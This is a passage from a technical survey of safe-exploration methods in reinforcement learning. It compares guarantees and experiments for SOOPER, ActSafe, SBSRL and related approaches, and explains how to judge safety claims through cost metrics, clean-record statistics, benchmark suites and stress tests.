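In the image test, the agent saw three consecutive greyscale frames of 64 by 64 pixels. An image encoder from the earlier training turned the frames into a short list of numbers, and the ensemble learned to predict how that list changes rather than predicting pixels. The result therefore depends on whether the encoder kept the information that matters for safety.

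The race car was a remote-controlled model that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. It made 60 decisions per second, with delays in its motors and in the system that tracked its position. The cost of touching a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle bump counted less than a crash. The car could make some contact and still stay within the limit.

In most of the simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues averaged the cost over 128 runs. An average is the right measure for a limit on expected cost, but it can hide a few bad runs. They added up the costs without discounting, which is a stricter standard than the theorem's.

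Further tests examined what the prior contributes. One test halved the size of the goal in a navigation task, making it harder to find. An agent that started from the prior learned the task, while agents that started from scratch did not learn it within 200 episodes. Replacing the prior with a hand-written rule that only brakes also kept the costs within the limit, but the agent learned more slowly. Another test disturbed every action at random by up to 0.25 on a scale from $-1$ to 1. The prior was cautious enough to keep the agent within its cost limit, even though nobody had trained the prior for such disturbances.

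### Certifying the whole policy before it runs

SOOPER can start an episode with a policy that might exceed the budget, because it can interrupt that policy. The alternative is to check the whole policy against the model beforehand and run it only if it passes.

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) takes this route. Its algorithm, ActSafe, starts with at least one policy known to be safe and considers only policies that stay within budget under every plausible model. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the task reward and runs whichever of these policies is expected to visit the states where the model is most uncertain. As uncertainty falls, more policies qualify. After those episodes, it maximises reward among the qualifying policies.

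With probability at least $1-\delta$, ActSafe stays within budget in every episode, and its final policy is near-optimal among those it could safely reach. It makes much the same assumptions as SOOPER: Gaussian noise, Lipschitz dynamics and cost, a known norm bound and a safe seed. The bound on the number of exploratory episodes grows with the sixth power of their length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64. ActSafe does not guarantee any minimum reward during these episodes.

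As and colleagues tested the Gaussian process version on a pendulum and a cart-pole. It never behaved unsafely in ten exploratory episodes, but a version that planned with the average model alone did. Planning cautiously somewhat lowered the first version's reward. For tasks with camera images, they used neural networks and first let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour, which they compare to supervised practice in a controlled setting. The agent then violated its constraints much less than the comparison methods did, though this result excludes any accidents in the first 200,000 steps.

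ActSafe's separate exploration phase is most useful when rewards are rare. On navigation tasks that gave no reward until the robot reached its goal, ActSafe did far better than an agent that pursued reward from the start, and broke its constraint once. The phase also produces a model that designers can reuse for another task.

SBSRL, the method that Vignola and colleagues published in May 2026, also certifies whole policies, but against a finite number of sampled models. It has no separate exploration phase and no bonus. Instead, it treats exploration as another constraint. In each episode, the agent chooses the policy $\pi$ with the highest predicted reward that satisfies

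$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta_\zeta\ \text{ for every sampled model } f^m,\qquad J_{\sigma}(\pi)\ge d_\sigma,$$

where $J_\sigma$ is the total uncertainty the policy should encounter, and $d_\sigma$ is the least the designers will accept. If the most rewarding policy already passes through enough unfamiliar states, the exploration constraint changes nothing. When no safe policy can satisfy it, there is little left to learn, and the agent stops exploring.

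The margin $\Delta_\zeta$ allows for the distance $\zeta$ between the real dynamics and the closest sample:

$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\,\sqrt{n_s}\;\frac{T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}$$

For episodes of $T=100$ steps, four state variables, a maximum cost per step of $C_{\max}=1$ and noise of 0.1, a sample within 0.001 of the truth requires a margin of 200. No policy would qualify, because an episode can cost at most 100. Reducing the margin to 1 requires a sample within 0.000005 of the truth, and the number of samples needed rises steeply as this distance shrinks.

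Given enough samples, every policy that SBSRL runs respects the budget with probability at least $1-2\delta$. The proof requires Gaussian noise, a known norm bound, and a policy that stays within budget by a margin under every initially plausible model. If the prior model and kernel are also Lipschitz and the information gain grows slowly enough, exploration ends after finitely many episodes with a near-optimal policy. This policy is near-optimal only among those that the agent can reach from its safe seed through a continuous series of safe policies.

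On the pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy sooner than ActSafe did, whether ActSafe used three or five exploratory episodes. Vignola and colleagues also first trained a neural-network version on recordings from a remote-controlled race car, then ran it on the car. Over three runs, it improved on its starting policy and stayed within its cost limit. A version that applied the limit only to the average of the ensemble's cost estimates incurred higher costs.

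SBSRL does not require designers to tune an exploration bonus, a requirement that Vignola and colleagues consider a weakness of SOOPER. SOOPER has the stronger guarantee on reward because it limits the loss over all of training, not just at the end. It also does not have to find a policy that passes under every sample at once. SOOPER seems the better fit for a system that already has a good backup and must keep working while it learns.

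### Interventions and emergency stops

Two older methods also interrupt the exploring policy. One is SAILR, which Wagener, Boots and Cheng introduced in 2021. Its backup policy intervenes when an action looks too risky compared with what the backup would do. Like SOOPER, SAILR treats each intervention during training as the end of the run, so the agent learns to avoid interventions. SAILR's designers set the penalty for an intervention by hand, while SOOPER calculates the final reward from the rewards the prior policy would go on to collect.

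Wendl and colleagues, whose own method competes with SAILR, point out that SAILR's guarantee of a good final policy depends on interventions becoming rare. They say nobody has given conditions under which this happens. SAILR's advantage is that its backup policy can be very simple. If stopping is always safe, a rule that brakes is enough, and it needs no information about the task.

MASE, which Wachi and others introduced in 2023, uses an emergency stop to limit the probability of entering an unsafe state, rather than the average cost. The agent needs a stop action that works in every state, which Wendl and colleagues describe as being able to stop time. A conveyor belt or a slow robot arm nearly meets this requirement, but a car at speed keeps moving after the driver brakes, and a drone that cuts its motors falls.

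### Tuning a finished policy

Another way to limit the risk is to have the agent learn almost everything before it runs on the real system. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025), the agent learns its whole policy from recorded runs. The policy takes a target total reward and a target total cost as extra inputs, and it imitates the recorded runs that came closest to those totals.

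The policy doesn't reliably hit its targets. In a simulated task where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, setting the cost target at the limit led to an actual cost of 2.23 times the limit. The method, called Provably Lifetime Safe RL, therefore tunes the two targets on the real system with a search like SafeOpt's, starting from a pair known to be safe. After tuning, the robot's cost was 0.77 times the limit, and its normalised reward had dropped only from 0.47 to 0.41.

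This method was the only one of seven whose average cost stayed within the limit on all nine simulated tasks. The same policy without tuning exceeded the limit on two of them. With high probability, every pair of targets the method tries is safe, and the final pair is near-optimal. The proof assumes a known Lipschitz constant for the cost as a function of the targets.

Searching over two numbers takes far fewer trials than training a policy, so there are fewer chances for an accident. But the agent can only choose among behaviours that its policy has already learned. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that near-optimal targets do not make the policy near-optimal, and that a few unsafe trials may still occur if the Gaussian process is inaccurate.

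### Safe exploration from human judgments

Sometimes the only information about safety is people's opinions of what the agent did. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for language models. Evaluators judge which of two responses is more helpful or less harmful, and whether a single response meets a standard of harmlessness. The model should become more helpful while its average harmlessness $V_g$ stays above a threshold $b$.

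Many training methods let the policy cross the threshold temporarily and then correct it. Chen and colleagues require every policy that produces responses during training to stay above it. This includes the slightly altered policies that the algorithm tries in order to find out which changes help. There is no backup to switch to. Training starts from a policy known to meet the standard and maximises

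$$V_r+\eta\,\log(V_g-b),$$

where $V_r$ is helpfulness and $\eta$ a small positive number. The logarithm falls without limit as the margin $V_g-b$ approaches zero, so it pushes the policy away from the threshold. When the margin shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, the push becomes ten times as strong. The algorithm replaces the margin with the lower end of a confidence bound and limits each update so that it uses up at most half of that amount.

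Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy run in training meets the standard. The proof assumes, among other things, a known relationship between people's answers and the true quality of the responses. In a language-model test, helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74 and no policy fell below the threshold. The comparison method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies fell below the threshold during training.

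The test adjusted only eight numbers in a model with three billion parameters, but with 256 simulated evaluators for every question, a run of 300 updates used more than 150 million judgments. No panel of people could provide that many. In theory, the number of judgments needed grows roughly with the eighth power of the required precision, so halving the permitted error multiplies it by about 256.

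### Finding a safe prior, and starting again

All these methods start from something that is already safe, and SOOPER needs a complete policy. For their simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the priors in simulators with randomly varied physics and added a safety penalty wherever the variants disagreed about the next state. They also tried priors with three degrees of caution on one navigation task. SOOPER stayed within the limit and learned to perform well with all three, so a designer who is unsure can choose a very cautious prior.

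A prior that isn't cautious enough is a more serious problem. If the real car differs from the simulator by more than the designers allowed for, the prior may exceed the budget by itself. The switching rule then switches to an unsafe policy, and the rule's estimate of that policy's cost may be too low to show this. Designers can measure the prior's cost on the real system first, but that means running a policy that may be unsafe.

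SOOPER, ActSafe and SBSRL also need a reset after every episode. SOOPER's regret proof requires episodes to become gradually longer, and with $\gamma=0.99$ the thousandth episode must last about 690 steps. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both list learning from a single run without resets as an open problem.

The rover on Mars cannot be reset, and if its budget counts only driving on over-steep ground, the switching rule will not keep it out of the crater. Its designers would also have to count losing a way home against the budget, and give the rover a prior policy that can drive it back.

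## Checking a claim that exploration was safe

Like SOOPER, whose guarantee did not cover the version that drove the race car, many methods come with both a proof and an experiment, and a reader has to work out what each one covers. It helps to ask these questions in order:

1. What does the guarantee limit, with what probability, and over what period?
2. Which of its assumptions did anyone check on this system?
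3. Did the experiment run the algorithm in the proof or a modified version?
4. What did the experimenters count, and in which episodes?
5. How many independent trials produced the count?
6. What happened under worse conditions?

### From the theorem to the program

A 99% safety guarantee for each step is much weaker than one for the whole run, because it allows an average of ten failures in 1,000 steps. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of safety for each of its tests, along with the number of violations during training. Both figures can be correct, but to interpret the bound, the reader needs to know which policy it covers and for how long.

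The next step is to check the assumptions behind the claim. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) reports 100% safety on tasks that include flying a quadrotor with ten state variables through a loop. Its method allows an action only if a learned backup policy could still bring the system to a small certified region. The proof requires exact knowledge of how the quadrotor moves, which is easy to have in simulation because the controller and the simulator can use the same equations. On a real quadrotor, someone would have to bound the difference between those equations and how the machine actually moves.

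It helps to sort any method's assumptions into those the designers measured, those that follow from physics, and those the designers chose because the results looked right. Designers measure a car's braking distance, for example, but they nearly always choose the norm bound of a Gaussian process by whether the results look right.

The program may also differ from what was proved. Yun and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the safety condition holds at every moment of the backup trajectory, but their program checks it only at a finite list of times. This gap is small, and a limit on how fast the system changes can close it. Other gaps are larger. Vignola and colleagues point out that earlier methods lost their guarantees when they replaced an intractable worst-case calculation with rules of thumb. Wendl and colleagues' main proof takes the cost function as known, but their practical version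 learns it from data. If the learned function underestimates the cost of a collision, the switching rule may hand over control too late. Fixing $\beta$ at 2 is another difference between proof and program.

### What the experimenters counted

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue that a safety measure should include everything the agent does in training, not just its behaviour in separate tests. Many papers don't follow this advice. *CAPSULE* (2026) reports far fewer violations than competing methods, but its results come from ten evaluation episodes after each training update. Agents often act more randomly in training than in evaluation, so such a count can leave out the accidents that safe exploration is supposed to prevent. Yun and colleagues' 100% also comes from finished policies, not from training.

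Ray and colleagues recommend the *cost rate* $\rho_c$, which is the total cost of training divided by the total number of steps. If episodes last $T$ steps and the budget is $d$, the average training episode was within budget when $\rho_c T\le d$. They admit that early harm can have less effect on the rate as the run gets longer. An agent that spends 1,000 steps in danger during its first 100,000 has a cost rate of 0.01. If it then stays out of danger until step 1,000,000, the rate drops to 0.001, although the harm is the same.

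*CRAX* instead measures how far the agent exceeds its budget, averaged over training:

$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt$$

Here training runs from step $T_0$ to step $T_1$, and $\hat C(t)$ is the cost per episode in an evaluation after $t$ steps. Suppose the budget is 25, and the agent's cost is 50 per episode for the first half of training and zero for the second. The average is 25, so the cost rate doesn't reveal that the agent was over budget for half of training, but this measure gives 0.5, an average excess of half the budget. However, it ignores any cost within the budget, so an agent with a cost of 24 per episode throughout scores zero, even if that means 24 unsafe steps in every episode.

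A rover that never leaves its landing site gets a perfect score on both measures, so experimenters also need to measure progress, such as reward or area explored. Area explored isn't enough by itself either, because a rover that takes too many risks may map a lot of ground before it gets stuck. The fairest comparison is with the area that an agent with perfect information could safely explore, but experimenters can calculate that area only if they already have the map.

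An average cost can also hide a rare disaster. If 999 episodes have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 1,000, the average is 1. The worst episode's cost reveals the disaster, but it tends to rise with the number of episodes, so it is only comparable between runs of the same length. A reported maximum may also be a maximum of averages. For most of their simulations, the largest cost that Wendl and colleagues report is the largest of their 128-run averages, so one run with a cost of 1,280 among 127 with a cost of 0 would appear as 10. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports the probability of safety next to the average cost, which helps to separate frequent small violations from rare large ones.

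A count of hard resets depends on how long the agent waits before asking for help, and it ignores how much harm was done. Experimenters can correct for this by recording the cause of each reset and the time the agent spent stuck beforehand.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has the same probability $p$ of failing in every episode, independently of the others. The probability of $n$ episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

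$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 episodes without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, because an agent that failed more often than that would complete all 300 without a failure less than one time in twenty. A single failure in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure, or 1,000 hours of robot time at two minutes per episode.

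Even a 1% limit is weak for a machine that has to keep working. The delivery robot with a 1% risk per trip would probably not survive 100 trips, and 300 episodes without a failure are barely enough to rule out that rate.

The calculation also assumes that episodes are independent, which is rarely true in experiments. Yun and colleagues trained ten policies and tested each in 1,000 episodes. If all 10,000 episodes were independent and none failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.03%. But testing one policy 1,000 times reveals little about the next policy the same method will produce. There are only ten observations of the method itself, and ten successes leave an upper limit of 26% on the chance that a new training run produces a policy bad enough to fail such a test. The main reason to expect a new policy to be safe is therefore the proof.

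Often the dependence is only partial. If $n$ episodes come in batches of $m$, such as all the runs on one day or one patch of ground, and outcomes within a batch have correlation $r$, a rough correction is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}.$$

With 300 episodes in batches of 30 and a correlation of 0.1, the record provides as much evidence as about 77 independent episodes, so the limit rises from 1% to nearly 4%.

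During exploration, the policy also changes as the agent learns, so a clean record limits only the average risk over the run. Suppose a rover spends 290 episodes on level ground with no risk, then 10 at a crater's rim with a 10% risk each time. It has a 35% chance of finishing all 300 without an accident. The average risk is only 0.33%, well inside the limit, but the current policy fails one time in ten. Safe exploration methods work outwards from familiar ground, so the most recent episodes are the relevant ones, and there are always few of them.

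Selective reporting can also produce a record with no failures. If each episode has a 1% chance of failure and a team tries 20 versions of its settings for 300 episodes each, there is a 63% chance that at least one version will finish without a failure. Readers therefore need to know how many versions the team tried.

Checking a cost budget takes fewer episodes when costs are small and frequent, but rare disasters are still easy to miss. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per episode has an 88% chance of not occurring in 128 episodes.

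*CRAX* measured how much results vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Across its easiest tasks, the 95% confidence interval averaged ±90% of the mean final score with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with twenty because the first three had similar scores by chance. Vignola and colleagues' race car result comes from three runs and Wendl and colleagues' from five, which is normal for hardware but limited evidence.

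### What the test suites measure

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) set the pattern for later suites. A simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Each step in which the robot enters a danger zone, hits a fragile vase or touches a moving object has a cost of 1. The suite has 18 tasks with constraints, and the layout changes in every episode so that the agent can't memorise a route.

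Ray and colleagues compared several algorithms, running each three times on all 18 tasks. The table shows each result as a fraction of the result for PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs. "Lagrangian" versions raise the penalty for costs when the agent is over budget. Constrained policy optimization tries to keep every policy within budget by solving a small constrained problem at each update.

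| Method | Reward | Excess cost at the end | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The method designed to respect the budget throughout training had more than twice the cost rate of the Lagrangian ones. Achiam helped to invent that method, so bias against it is an unlikely explanation. The Lagrangian agents were safer but earned a quarter to a third of PPO's reward. On these relative scales, their cost rates were about ten times their excess cost at the end, so a table of final results would have made them look much safer than they were.

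Ji and colleagues have since extended the suite as Safety-Gymnasium. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) used it to test filters that replace unsafe actions, and found that even approximate filters can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training. But *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the suite's design assumes a budget on expected total cost. To test methods that aim for survival at every step, the paper had to convert the budget $d$ into a per-step threshold of $d(1-\gamma)$, which is a different requirement. With $\gamma=0.99$, a budget of 25 becomes a threshold of 0.25.

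The Real-World RL suite comes from *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020). It adds delays, noise and safety limits to four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged, four-legged or humanoid body. The cart task, for example, limits the cart's position and acceleration and the pole's speed near the top. The study counted violations throughout training, but its agents ignored the limits. The published counts therefore indicate how dangerous the tasks are, not how well any safe method performs on them.

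Yuan and colleagues' safe-control-gym (2022) gives control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers a common set of robotics tasks. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) covers practical planning problems from operations research. It found significant differences between rewards at the end of training and in evaluation. It also warns that putting scores on a common scale can shrink large differences in violations and so favour methods with high reward.

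*CRAX*, the newest of these suites, has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty and runs on graphics processors. Its full evaluation took two weeks on one processor and would have taken nearly a year with Safety-Gymnasium. Two of its Lagrangian methods finished with similar results, but the one that adjusts its penalty more smoothly violated the budget less on every task where either method violated it. On two of the easiest tasks, even the algorithm that ignores costs ended within budget, so ending within budget there is weak evidence that a method is safe.

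The comparison in *CRAX* leaves out methods that learn a model of the system, including SOOPER, ActSafe and SBSRL, which have guarantees during training. The published comparisons of these three methods come from their own developers. Neither *CRAX* nor Safety Gym scores whether the agent can still get back, which is a serious omission for a rover that nobody can rescue. Ray and colleagues consider reversibility a flawed standard because it rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones.

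### Provoking the failures

A method that works under the conditions its designers expected may fail when one of them changes, as GoOSE did on ground where the rover often slid sideways. A tester can change the physics in smaller steps, for example by adding mass or reducing friction, to find where violations begin, which a pass at one setting doesn't show.

Delays are harder to notice. The cart in the earlier example needs 22.5 metres to hold its speed for a second and then stop. If its position readings are half a second old, it is 5 metres closer to the wall than they show. At a reading of 22.5 metres, the plan would pass the safety check, but the cart would hit the wall if its braking were at its weakest.

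Dulac-Arnold and colleagues delayed actions and observations by up to 20 steps, and both their algorithms performed worse as the delay grew. Delaying rewards did much less harm, except on the humanoid task. On the other tasks, performance didn't drop significantly until the delay reached about 100 steps. These results measure reward, so they don't show how many extra violations the delays caused. Vignola and colleagues' race car had real delays, so they gave the agent its last five measurements instead of only the latest. This partly solved the problem but increased the observation to 45 numbers.

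Missing information can also make an agent less safe. In *CRAX*, agents that saw camera images instead of exact measurements earned less reward and had more trouble staying within budget, particularly with an external camera. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images. These agents had trained with the camera from the start, so the results don't show what happens when a sensor fails halfway through a run, which is harder for an agent that has never had to do without that sensor.

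The last test is for hazards that the safety signal leaves out. Safety Gym's easier navigation tasks contain a vase that the agent can hit without any cost. A tester who logs those collisions can see how the agent treats objects that nobody told it to protect. The Real-World RL suite can also record violations without showing them to the agent, so a tester could give the cart its position limit and secretly log its acceleration. Ray and colleagues' results suggest that agents will violate limits more often when the signal omits them, since PPO, which had no cost signal, had four times the cost rate of PPO-Lagrangian.

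A backup policy can hide weaknesses in a learned controller. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that the controller may come to rely on the safety system around it. Testers should therefore count the backup's interventions as well as safety violations and, in simulation, test the controller with the backup switched off.

### The method families side by side

The table lists one representative work from each family. The guarantee and the test result in the same row are often for different versions of the algorithm.

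| Family and example | Guarantee, if the assumptions hold | What the designers must supply | Largest system tested | Hardware evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying one setting at a time (Sui and colleagues) | Every setting tried is safe, jointly over the run | Kernel, norm bound, Lipschitz constant, safe seed | Controllers with a few adjustable numbers | A related method tuned a real pendulum in 30 safe trials |
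| Safety critic (Thananjeyan and colleagues) | None | Recorded failures | Robot arm guided by camera images | Surgical research arm, with some violations |
| Lyapunov function (Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017) | The system stays in the region of attraction, jointly over the run | Stable initial policy, Lyapunov function, Lipschitz constants, valid error bounds | Pendulum with 2 state variables | None |
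| Return on a grid (Turchetta and colleagues, 2016) | Every visited state is safe and returnable, jointly over the run | Exact moves, norm bound, Lipschitz constant, safe seed | Map of 8,400 squares | None; simulation on real Martian terrain |
| Planned return (Prajapat and colleagues, 2025) | The system stays within its limits and can reach a terminal safe set, jointly over the run | Norm bounds, Lipschitz constants, terminal safe set, backup policy | Drone with 6 state variables | None |
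| Learned reset policy (Eysenbach and colleagues) | None | Reset reward, hard resets when needed | Simulated running robots | None in 2017; later reset policies ran on robot arms |
| Prior policy (Wendl and colleagues) | Expected cost within budget, jointly over all episodes | Safe prior policy, norm bound, Lipschitz constants | Pole on a cart, controlled from camera images | Race car, five runs, within the limit |
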